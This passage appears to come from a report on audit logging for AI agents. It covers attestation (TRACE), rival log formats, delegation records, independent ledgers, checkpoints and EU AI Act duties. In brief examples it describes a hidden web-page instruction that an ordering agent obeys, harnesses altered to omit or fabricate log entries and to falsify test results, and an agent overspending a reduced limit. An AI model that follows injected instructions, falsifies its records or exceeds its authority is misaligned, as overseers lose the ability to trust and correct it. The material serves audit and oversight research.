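### TRACE and attested hardware

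On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would govern TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. This TRACE is unrelated to the research framework of the same name. The security company OPAQUE contributed the specification, which it developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In June, *TRACE v0.1* was a developer preview, and changes to it could still break existing software.

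TRACE addresses whether an outsider can trust the software that keeps the record. Some processors support attestation, in which they run a program in a protected area, compute a digest of the code loaded there, and sign the digest with a key that the machine's owner can't extract. Anyone who knows the digest of the approved version can check that the same code ran.

A TRACE record is a signed statement, backed by attestation, that an agent ran under a particular policy, in a verified hardware environment, on data of a given class, and with identified tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) compares the record to a tamper-resistant receipt and reports that developers downloaded the reference library nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often fetch the same library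 repeatedly.

OPAQUE's chief executive told the magazine that widespread use of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". Limiting agents effectively depends on having a good policy, and the claim about proof is too strong. If B had run its refund agent in attested hardware, the record could prove that version 3.2 ran unmodified, but that version resends a payment after a time-out. A list of the tools involved would include C's refund tool but might not show that it ran twice.

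TRACE would be more useful combined with a detailed log. The shop could then check that B's recorder was the published version, not one B had altered to skip certain payments. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this combination as future work but warn that a stolen attestation key or a route outside the protected area would defeat it.

### One refund call in four formats

These formats disagree even about a single tool call. The table has B's first request to C, the one that timed out, with OpenTelemetry for comparison:

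| Format | Record of the call | The $40 | The missing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | `tool_call`, perhaps after a `decision` | Hidden in a hash | Outcome `timeout` |
| Verifiable Agent Conversations | `tool-call` | In full | No `tool-result`, or one marked as an error |
| Agent Flight Recorder | One event with eight fields | In full, usually encrypted | An error under "effects" |
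| OpenTelemetry | `execute_tool` span | Absent by default | An error type |

Counting records wouldn't give a reliable number of calls. Flight Recorder would have one event for each of B's two attempts, while Sharif's draft is inconsistent within its own example. The sanctions check has a `tool_call` before it and a `tool_response` after it, but the payment has a `decision` before it, a `tool_call` after it and no response. A program that paired calls with responses would report that the payment had received no answer.

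The formats also define "parent" differently. In OpenTelemetry, it means the larger step that a step belongs to. In Sharif's draft, it means the previous record in the log, even if the two records are unrelated. Birkholz and colleagues use it for an earlier message in a branching conversation. If a program merged the three logs and followed the parent links to find what caused the refund, the links from Sharif's format could lead it to an unrelated record.

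The drafts also differ in how they identify the actor. Sharif requires an identifier for the agent and makes the model optional. Birkholz and colleagues require the model and its provider, and make the name of the agent software optional. Two logs of the same session, one conforming to each draft, might therefore share no identifier for the actor.

None of the formats requires the shared operation identifier that the refund case needed. Flight Recorder comes closest, linking B's event back to A's request, but that link wouldn't add anything to the records of C's payment server.

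### A shared core with sector profiles

More formats keep appearing. Bindschaedler and colleagues list three other projects for tamper-evident agent logs, called AI Action Ledger, AIR and ProofTrail. Education had trouble with just two standards, and there are now at least eight formats for agent records, counting these three, *Agent Record* and the four described above, but not monitoring products.

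One compromise is a small core of fields that every vendor records, plus profiles for particular sectors. Banks could add sanctions checks and hospitals could add patient identifiers without waiting for each other. This would avoid a problem in Sharif's draft, which includes an optional sanctions field for every agent, even those that only edit code.

The core needs more than the fields the existing formats share. For a tool call, both internet drafts require a session identifier, an action type, the tool's name, and either the arguments or their hash. These shared fields leave out the time, the result and the agent, so a reader couldn't tell from them which of the two refund calls came first. A useful core would also need those three fields and an operation identifier, and most vendors would have to change something to supply them.

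A shared format would also need rules for empty fields. As in education, vendors may skip optional fields and invent values for compulsory ones. The best compromise seems to be making the policy version field compulsory but allowing "none" and "unknown" as answers, as "none" is also a useful finding for an auditor.

It may be better to divide the profiles by type of action, such as paying, sending, deleting and reading personal data, than by sector. A hospital's agent might read patient files, pay suppliers and send email, and a shop's agent also pays suppliers and sends email. If the health and retail profiles each defined a payment, the definitions could become inconsistent, and a payment company like C would have to support both. A single payment profile would avoid this. Caliper's profiles are mostly divided by activity. Sector bodies would still help decide which profiles their members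 must use and how long to keep the records.

Sharif proposes public registries of action types and outcomes, which somebody would have to maintain. Each new entry would need a published specification. Registering an entry is slower than using an open map but faster than waiting for a new version of a standard. Whoever added `refund` would at least have to state whether it meant the request, the payment or the money's arrival, although other vendors might still ignore the definition.

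## Recording delegation between agents from different vendors

An auditor might still be unable to tell on whose authority an agent acted, even if every vendor used the same format and recorded every action correctly.

Suppose Priya and Sam work in the same office. Priya lets an ordering agent spend up to $1,000, and Sam lets a catering agent spend up to $500. The agents come from different vendors, but both pay from the office's account using the same secret key. The payment service logs two payments:

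| Time | Account | Action | Amount | Payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Office | Paid | $300 | Northside Stores |
| 09:15 | Office | Paid | $800 | Northside Stores |

The log would not show which agent made which payment. If the ordering agent made the $800 payment and the catering agent made the other, both kept to their limits. If it was the other way round, the catering agent overspent by $300.

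### Why the log can't settle it

Giving each agent its own key would solve this case, because the log could then record which agent acted. It wouldn't help if Priya and Sam both used the ordering agent, since the log would show the same agent for both payments, whichever budget the money came from.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this result. Let E be the recorded events, C the causal links between them, and a the details of each event, such as its time and amount. Let R be the assignment of each event to the delegation it came under. An ordinary log contains the first three but not R, so for two different assignments R and R′:

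log(E, C, a, R) = (E, C, a) = log(E, C, a, R′)

Nobody can infer the right assignment from the log. This follows almost directly from the assumption that nothing in the log depends on the delegation. Real logs, however, often contain clues. If the $800 had gone to a computer shop, an auditor would reasonably guess that it came from Priya's budget, but could not be certain.

The paper's six-event example doesn't work because its two ways of dividing the events between two delegations, by trace and by tool, produce the same groups. The general proof doesn't depend on the example.

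*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, August 2026) proposes a common agent architecture and cites this result as a reason to send delegation identifiers with every task.

### The extra record

Two additions remove the ambiguity about which delegation an action used. Someone has to record each delegation when it is made, with an identifier, the person who granted it, the agent that received it and its limits. The record of each action also has to include the identifier of the delegation it used. If Priya's budget is labeled D1 and Sam's is labeled D2, an $800 payment marked D2 is $300 over Sam's $500 limit.

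An agent that could write its own identifiers might label the overspending as D1. Mishra and Sharad therefore route every tool call through a gateway, a program that issues the identifiers and ties each one to a person who has logged in. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway records "unknown", so that nobody mistakes a missing record for an action without a delegation. Each delegation also names its parent, so a search for D1 can include everything done by agents that the ordering agent brought in.

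In a small test, these fields added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The gateway can't record calls that bypass it, and it can't determine whether Priya would have wanted a particular purchase.

### Causal links and authority links

A causal link shows that one call followed from another. An authority link shows that somebody entitled to do so had allowed the agent to make the call. The two often diverge:

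| Situation | Causal link | Authority link |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering agent buys the monitors Priya requested | From her request to the payment | From her budget to the payment |
| A scheduled job buys cables the next day from the same budget | None between the two payments | Both payments come from her budget |
| The ordering agent has the catering agent buy a desk | From one agent to the other | None, if Priya didn't let the agent delegate spending |

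Trace identifiers supply only the causal link. The `traceparent` value doesn't include who granted permission, what it allows or when it expires. Vendors could send a delegation identifier alongside it, but they would have to agree on who may issue one and what it covers.

Mishra and Sharad used simulations to show how poorly traces can match delegations. When an agent read from several tools in parallel, one delegation's events were typically split into 35 unconnected pieces. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events in that workflow and 4% in one with many retries. It recovered all of them in a third workflow, where agents brought in other agents, because the simulator happened to give each delegation one connected trace. These results show that the problem can be severe, but they don't measure how common it is in real deployments.

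Even together, the two links don't cover everything. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to add a $90 warranty, and the ordering agent follows it. The agent bought the warranty because it read the page, and the money came from Priya's budget, but nobody had authorized the agent to take instructions from the page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one graph for who passed authority to whom and another for where content came from.

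### The delegation audit draft

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT proposed a way to record both kinds of link in the internet draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They dropped "AI" from the title when they revised the draft on 7 September.

One motivating case is an agent that makes payments for a user. Financial rules such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive require companies to show who made a transaction and who authorised it. But an ordinary log might contain only "payment executed", which leaves out what the user asked for, who approved the payment and how the task reached the agent.

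The draft says that an audit has to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, and proposes a type of record for each. For Priya's order, they might look like this:

| What it covers | Record type | Who produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Interaction | The user's side | "Get us two monitors for under $1,000" |
| Delegation | Delegation | The agent that delegates | The ordering agent lets a supplier's agent reserve two monitors until noon |
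| Authorisation | Authorisation transition | Not fixed | Priya cuts the budget to $700 |
| Execution | Action | The agent, or the service that acts | The payment service pays $650 |

The draft is unclear about the last row. One passage has agents generating action records, while another has the records coming from the boundary where the action took effect, which suggests the payment service. The draft's diagram also includes "service records", which aren't among its four types. An auditor would trust a payment record from the payment service much more than one from the agent under suspicion, but the example action record has no field for who wrote it. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave that distinction to a later specification.

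The draft describes all its field names as placeholders, and it is still an individual proposal that expires on 11 March 2027. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

### Passing the audit context

The draft links the different companies' records through an audit context, a small set of data that travels with each request. It could travel in HTTP headers or inside the access token that the agent presents to a service. For Priya's order, it might contain:

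```json
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "trace-81",
  "parent_id": "request-7",
  "delegation_chain": ["priya", "ordering-agent"]
}
```

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest building on the existing trace context, but note that it would need extensions for identity, delegation and the state of authorisation.

The delegation chain lists only names. If Priya gave the ordering agent one budget for monitors and another for travel, both delegations would have the same chain, and an auditor would have to follow `parent_id` back to the original request to tell them apart. Giving each delegation its own identifier would be more direct.

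Passing the context on could also let a supplier learn who took part earlier in the task and roughly how large the task was. To prevent this, the draft has a company replace the chain with an opaque identifier whenever a request leaves the company, and only that company can match the identifier to the chain. An auditor then needs the company's help to read the chain.

### Identity and consent across vendors

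Two vendors can each have an agent called `ordering-agent`, so a name is useful only if there is a reliable way to find out who is responsible for the agent. The draft gives each agent an identifier that applies within one organisation's "trust domain" and a short-lived credential tied to the agent's own key. Another vendor can rely on that identifier only if it recognises the domain.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) regard shared identity as a foundation for auditing across organisations. They warn that vendors may adopt incompatible identity systems and that no institution is clearly responsible for making them work together.

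Older systems also make delegation harder to record. The draft builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the draft's announcement, asked for guidance on what happens to a delegation chain when one step uses a cookie or an ordinary API key instead. The office's shared key is one example, and unless the request also carries a trustworthy audit context, the payment service can confirm only that someone had the key.

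A delegation record should also show that both sides agreed to the delegation. If only the catering agent's vendor writes "Priya's agent asked us to buy a desk", that doesn't prove Priya's agent did. In the draft's example, the delegating agent produces the record, so it could understate the authority it handed over.

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) tested a design in which both companies sign each delegation. When an attacker had the receiving company's key, designs with one signature accepted a false claim about who had delegated the task, while the two-signature design rejected it. In a local test with 30 tasks, adding the evidence increased the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The design fails if both companies collude or an attacker has both keys, and it depends on a trusted list of companies and their keys.

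### Authority that changes midway

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent spends several days negotiating for server hardware. The company authorises $20,000 by mistake, then cuts the limit to the intended $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller may already have acted on the deal, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

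The draft treats authorisation as something that changes over time. Each authorisation transition record gives the old permission, the new one, what triggered the change and who made it. An auditor who read these records in order could establish, for example, that an agent's limit was $10,000 when it closed a deal.

That would prove the breach but not explain it, so the action record should also contain the limit the agent relied on and the time it last checked that limit. If the recorded limit is $20,000, the agent was probably using an old permission. If it is $10,000, the agent had the correct limit and exceeded it, which is a more serious fault.

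Revocation is harder to follow when authority comes from several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent line of authorisation is valid. If Priya withdraws her permission, the ordering agent can still work for Sam. A log entry with only "agent authorised" would be true, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had kept buying things for Priya.

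Delegated budgets can also add up to more than the delegating agent has. Sharma and Shah require that an agent never pass on more authority than it has, but an agent with a $1,000 budget could follow that rule and still give two other agents $800 each. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving money against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit before a payment goes ahead. To check afterwards whether the overall limit was respected, an auditor would need a record of every payment made under the parent budget, including those by other vendors' agents.

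### Requests that were never precise

In the September draft's second example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the records to show which of the three agents was at fault.

If the user's agent asked for "cheap, economy" and the agency's agent passed on only "cheap", an auditor could find the step in the records where "economy" disappeared. But if the business-class seat was on sale for less than any economy seat, all three agents could have followed the request, because the user had never said that the ticket must be refundable. Under the draft, the auditor is supposed to determine whether an agent's behaviour matched the user's intent, but records can contain only what the user said or approved.

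For payments, one solution is to ask the user for a more precise approval later. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. A mandate for "one non-refundable business-class ticket, $310" would leave much less to argue about. But the user has to read it, and an agent that asks for approval at every step saves little time.

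Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on what terms such as "delivery" and "place order" mean, and that each agent issue a structured statement of the terms before committing. If one agent's statement defines "delivery" as arrival at the warehouse and the other's defines it as dispatch from the factory, software could stop the deal before anyone ships anything.

A vocabulary for agents should have separate fields for the user's own words, the agent's interpretation and the terms the user approved. If it had only one "intent" field, a vendor could record its agent's interpretation there, and a reader might mistake that interpretation for the user's request.

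### Who keeps the joined record

Someone still has to combine the records. Guidance from an international AI safety meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 assigns this job to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. In the kettle refund, that would be vendor A. This is practical because A knows which tasks it delegated and can require B to return its records as a condition of the work.

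However, A may be the party under audit. If A's agent had delegated the refund twice by mistake, A would have a reason to leave the second delegation out of the record. A also might not know about other agents that B brought in. Some deployments have no coordinator. For example, when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent in a marketplace, neither company coordinates the other.

Kühlewind and Birkholz instead have each participant record its own part, with shared identifiers that let an auditor join the parts later. They say accountability requires an auditing service independent of the user, agent or tool it records. But they let an agent's operator run the recorder, and the September version adds an option for each agent to have its own audit store and send records to the other agent's store. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operator. Their design can't deal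 with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the operators.

Reid and colleagues similarly propose that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, with a shared log that reveals later changes.

The two approaches can be combined. A is best placed to assemble the joined record, so it could do that while B and C keep their signed originals and send copies to the shop. If A left out a delegation that B had received, the shop could find it in B's copy. If A and B both left it out, the shop would have only C's record of the payment, with no delegation to explain it.

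## Checking agent logs against what ran

A shared vocabulary could specify how A and B should record a delegation, but it couldn't make them record it. A validator would accept a log that omitted the delegation. To check whether a log is complete and true, an auditor has to compare it with something else, preferably a record that another party wrote.

Most agents don't come with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for such a record. It found none, and neither did a second model from another company. The researchers also altered one harness so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

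Records can lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so a log of completed actions could reasonably omit them, but an auditor who used that log to determine what the model had attempted would get the wrong answer.

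### What an application reports and what the machine observes

An agent's software may log that it ran a Python script even if the script never ran. The operating system's records can show that a process called `python` started, changed a file and connected to a server, but not which agent asked for it. If two agents start Python in the same second, matching the two sets of records by time could attribute a process to the wrong agent.

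*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a program that collects both kinds of evidence. The program can take records from the agent's application, a gateway that relays requests to a model, the software running the model, and the operating system. It keeps the original records and builds a graph showing where each piece of evidence came from.

To link a reported command to a process, ExecWeave follows four steps:

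1. It extracts the program and its arguments from the agent's tool call, and skips commands it can't interpret.
2. It looks for processes that started in the next three seconds. It stops earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command.
3. It keeps the processes whose program name or arguments are compatible with the command.
4. It makes a link only if exactly one process remains.

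In symbols, if K(s) is the set of compatible processes for command s, the link φ(s) is:

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and ⊥ otherwise

The symbol ⊥ means no link. ExecWeave marks every such link as inferred and non-causal, and grades it D. On that scale, A means the evidence comes directly from system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system.

The rule can still make a false link if ExecWeave misses the real process but observes a similar one, because only one candidate then remains. Wong and Chen reproduced this error with synthetic events. In the same tests, a simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well, so they don't claim that the full method is more accurate.

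ExecWeave can easily miss a process, because its standard collector checks the list of running processes only at intervals. These are some of the results for processes of different lengths:

| Median time the process ran | Time between checks | Runs in which ExecWeave detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
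| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

A command that deletes a file can finish in a few milliseconds. ExecWeave also monitors file changes, so it might record the deletion but not which process was responsible.

Observation also increased the median running time, by 409% in the shortest test (from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds) and by 85% and 62% in two longer ones. The tests wrote many files and started many processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less.

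The one test with a real agent framework used AutoGen and a small model on the same computer. The model answered all four requests, and ExecWeave observed both the framework's process and its connection to the model. The test shows that the parts can work together, but one run can't show how reliably.

Wong and Chen have measured ExecWeave only on Linux, though it also runs on Windows and macOS. More fundamentally, it can't record what happens inside another company's systems. In the kettle refund, B could use it to confirm that B's software had connected to C's server, but not to observe either payment. B might not even get a correct count of the calls, because one network connection can carry several requests.

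### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues tested a more direct comparison. Their sandbox kept a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. The ledger recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the processes started and files changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own log, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the log and anything found only in the log as an invented or changed entry.

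Using only rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or changed text in 84 unaltered logs. Reading the log alone was much less accurate. In an earlier set of 115 pairs, one of the better AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

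The operating-system records mattered most when the harness gave false results to the model as well as to the log. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the recorded model traffic also contained the false pass. The test program's exit code, which the sandbox had recorded separately, showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

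A second record is weaker evidence if it comes from the same software as the first. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 short runs, then compared those records with a second set made as each tool finished. The comparison caught the deletion every time. But the same process made both sets, so a fault in it could have removed a call from both.

### Refusing to act without a record

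Even an independent record is useless if a database crash erases it. An operator can reduce this risk by not letting an agent act until the record is safely stored. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a checkpoint built on this principle.

Before each tool call, the agent's software requests permission from the checkpoint. The checkpoint applies the company's rules, writes its decision to a hash-chained log and returns the decision only after the database confirms that it is on disk. If any of these steps fails, the checkpoint returns an error instead, and an agent set to "fail closed" doesn't make the call.

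Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected the database, filled its storage, and crashed the checkpoint and the other services it relied on. There were 13 kinds of fault, with five runs of each and five runs without a fault. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received, which Shaw compared with the log:

| What the client received | Requests | Decisions found in the log |
|---|---|---|
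| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| An error | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |

Every decision that reached the client appeared in the log exactly once. To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw then let the database confirm records before writing them to disk. Crashes erased seven decisions that the client had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The hash chain still verified every time because the missing records were the newest.

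The main drawback was that the checkpoint rejected almost every request while the database was down. In a separate test with the real client library, a 20-second database outage in each one-minute run stopped 199 of 2,183 calls by agents set to fail closed.

The delay was small under light load. At 20 decisions a second, the median answer took 28 milliseconds, and writing the record accounted for about 45% of the server's time. One customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of requests answered within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 between runs. That is plenty for a shop issuing refunds, but might not be enough for a large company that checks every file its agents read. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision a second.

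These results come from one laptop, and Shaw built both the checkpoint and the program that checked it. The tests didn't include a power cut or a dishonest operator. The results also depend on every tool call going through the checkpoint, so they don't cover an agent that finds another route.

The log also records decisions rather than actions. It includes the 287 requests that got no answer, but the agent would not have acted on them if it was set to fail closed. In the kettle refund, the checkpoint could have allowed both of B's payments and recorded both decisions, and the customer would still have received $80 even though the log was complete.

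### Letting the agent continue

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent's internal steps, its exchanges with the model, and its contact with outside systems such as databases. Every record has an identifier, a time, and trace and span identifiers. If the package can't send a record to an OpenTelemetry service, it saves the record in a local file. If logging fails altogether, the agent keeps running, because "failures never block execution".

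The paper doesn't measure how many records this design loses. It is also unclear about how AgentTrace stores records of contact with outside systems, which are usually what an auditor cares about most. In one passage, AgentTrace stores them only through OpenTelemetry, with an optional local copy, while in another, every failed export falls back to a local file. An operator would need to test whether this fallback works before relying on it.

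Stopping is better when an action is hard to reverse and can wait. A customer can wait a minute for a refund, but the shop may never be able to explain a payment that left no record. Continuing is better when a delay would do more harm than a missing record. For example, a hospital agent that warns nurses about dangerous drug combinations should probably keep working when its log database is full. Continuing is also sensible for debugging. But AlSayyad and colleagues also present AgentTrace as a basis for security and accountability, and continuing is harder to defend for those purposes because anyone who can make the logging fail can then act without a record.

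A company doesn't have to make the same choice for every action. Shaw's system can let selected agents continue without a decision, but it first writes a gap marker to the local disk to record that the call ran unchecked. A shared vocabulary should include such a marker so that an auditor can distinguish a known gap from an unexplained one. Each marker needs to identify its call. In one of Shaw's tests, 65 calls had both a decision and a gap marker because the checkpoint answered after the client had stopped waiting, and an analyst who added the two lists would count those calls twice.

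Buyers should also check the settings. Shaw's system lets agents continue by default, even agents that are supposed to enforce a policy.

### Reconciling two vendors' records

To find out what happened inside C, someone has to reconcile the two vendors' records, because neither a better collector nor a stricter checkpoint at B would show it. An accountant does the same with a company's books and its bank statement, and a university can do it with a learning platform's launch records and a tool's usage records.

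Suppose the shop wants to check all of B's refund calls for March. It gets B's records of calls sent and C's records of calls received, and matches them by operation identifier and attempt number. It then looks for unmatched calls in both logs, because checking only one would miss calls recorded only in the other. The shop also needs C's records for the first few minutes of April, because C may have received B's last call after midnight.

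A mismatch is a reason to investigate and rarely an answer in itself:

| B's log | C's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A call | Nothing | The request never arrived; C lost its record; B logged a call it didn't make |
| Nothing | A payment | B's agent bypassed the log; B lost the record; someone else used B's key |
| A time-out | A payment | C's reply got lost, as in the kettle refund |
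| One call | Two payments | Software that B doesn't log resent the request; C paid twice by mistake |
| A call for $40 | A payment of $36 | C deducted a fee; B logged the amount before its software changed it; one record is wrong |

If B keeps only a sample of its traces, most of C's payments will have no match and the exercise is close to useless.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a similar example with invented records. A company's mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper therefore classes the email as undecidable until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

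Zhao and colleagues also prove that the agent's log alone cannot establish that a person approved every email. Suppose the agent sent three approved emails and logged them all. If it had also sent a fourth, unapproved email and left it out, the log would be the same, so no method that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart, even if every entry has a valid signature. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

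Model providers' records could be useful for checking agent logs. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the copies in their ledger exactly. An operator that later changed its own copy couldn't change the provider's, so the two would differ.

### Receipts from the service that acted

C could also confirm each call when it happens. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public log. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.

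In the kettle refund, the shop could have found two receipts from C. There would have been a receipt for the first payment even though C's reply to B never arrived, because receipts don't pass through B. The shop would still need the original request to confirm the $40, since the receipt contains only a hash of the request.

A receipt from C is particularly useful if C later denies receiving the call. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) similarly argues that a log entry or a successful transmission does not prove that another company received a message, so the receiver has to sign a receipt.

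Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Persuading services to issue receipts is harder. Figuera says adoption is zero and concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. A service could also sign a false receipt, and the public log could return only some of the receipts the owner asks for. If an agent acts without calling a participating service, no receipt is created.

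### Estimating what every log missed

Reconciling two logs finds actions that appear in only one of them. It can't find actions missing from both, but it may be possible to estimate how many there are.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose an auditor has the logs of an agent's calls and a separate record of the final state of a database. Sixty actions appear in both, 20 appear only in the logs and 15 only in the final state. The estimated number missing from both is:

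20 × 15 ÷ 60 = 5

The logs recorded 60 of the 75 actions visible in the final state, or 80%. If they also recorded 80% of all actions, their 80 entries imply a total of 100 actions, of which 95 appear in the logs, the final state, or both.

Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the software that forwarded their logs. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in no log. The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300, which is no longer clear evidence that the method meets Theodoro's 90% target.

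Without the record of the final state, the interval was right in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both logs. For refunds, the shop's bank statement could serve as that record, since it doesn't depend on the logging software at either B or C.

This method can't show which actions are missing, so it wouldn't settle a dispute about one payment. It can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval was right only 19% of the time but looked almost as precise as before.

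### What the records need in common

Theodoro's earlier simulations give some of the best evidence for a shared vocabulary. In one set of tasks, software matched records by what each action appeared to do, and the interval contained the true total only 40% of the time. The software could mistake two similar actions, such as two $40 refunds, for one. When every action had an exact identifier, the figure rose to 95%.

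That exact identifier came from the experiment's own ledger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The figure was 86% with the call identifier that the harness wrote, because the record of the final state didn't include that identifier. The shop therefore needs C to attach the operation identifier to the payment itself, and ideally the identifier would also appear on the bank statement.

The vendors also have to agree on how much each record covers. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run many operations in one script, the agent used it for 86% of its actions. The logs recorded each script as one call, and the interval was right only 76% of the time. If B logged a batch of 300 refunds as one call and C logged 300 payments, both logs would be correct, but the shop couldn't match their entries one to one.

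Shared definitions matter too, because two records can match by identifier even if B uses "refunded" for a request and C uses it for a payment. The vocabulary should also include required fields for who wrote each record and whether the writer observed the action, received a report of it or inferred it. Otherwise, C could copy B's report of a call into its own log, and an auditor might count the copy as independent confirmation.

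## The EU's logging duty and access to logs

An auditor can reconcile two vendors' records only if both vendors kept them and will hand them over. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs and lets public authorities obtain them. The Act doesn't specify a vocabulary for these logs, so two companies can both comply with logs that have no terms in common.

### What Article 12 requires

Under *Article 12* of the Act, a high-risk AI system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The Act never defines "event". It gives three purposes that the logs must serve:

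- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose)
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The three purposes do not include settling a dispute about one action. A log that showed when an agent's refunds suddenly doubled might serve all three without identifying the customer who received $80 for a $40 kettle.

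The Act names specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the list covers input data only when there was a match, a log that complies with it may not help auditors investigate a face that the system should have recognised but missed.

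Companies can misread the list too. BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance documentation, *Record-Keeping*, lists the four biometric items as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general. A hiring tool has no watchlist to search, so a developer following the documentation would have to leave the watchlist field empty or put something else in it.

### Which agents the duty covers

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, as defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes.

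A system can be high-risk under Annex I, as a regulated product or a safety component of one, or under Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking students' work and some police work. Whether Annex III covers a system depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same agent can therefore be inside or outside the logging duty depending on how its provider describes its use.

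| Agent | Does the logging duty apply? |
|---|---|
| The kettle refund agent | Probably not, because refunds aren't in Annex III |
| A coding agent like Replit's | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A bank's mortgage assistant | Yes if it assesses customers' creditworthiness, but perhaps not if it only explains products |
| An AI system that marks students' tests | Normally yes |
| An agent sold for ranking job applicants | Yes |
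| A general office agent that an employer sets up to rank applicants | Probably yes, and the employer may become the provider |

Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people.

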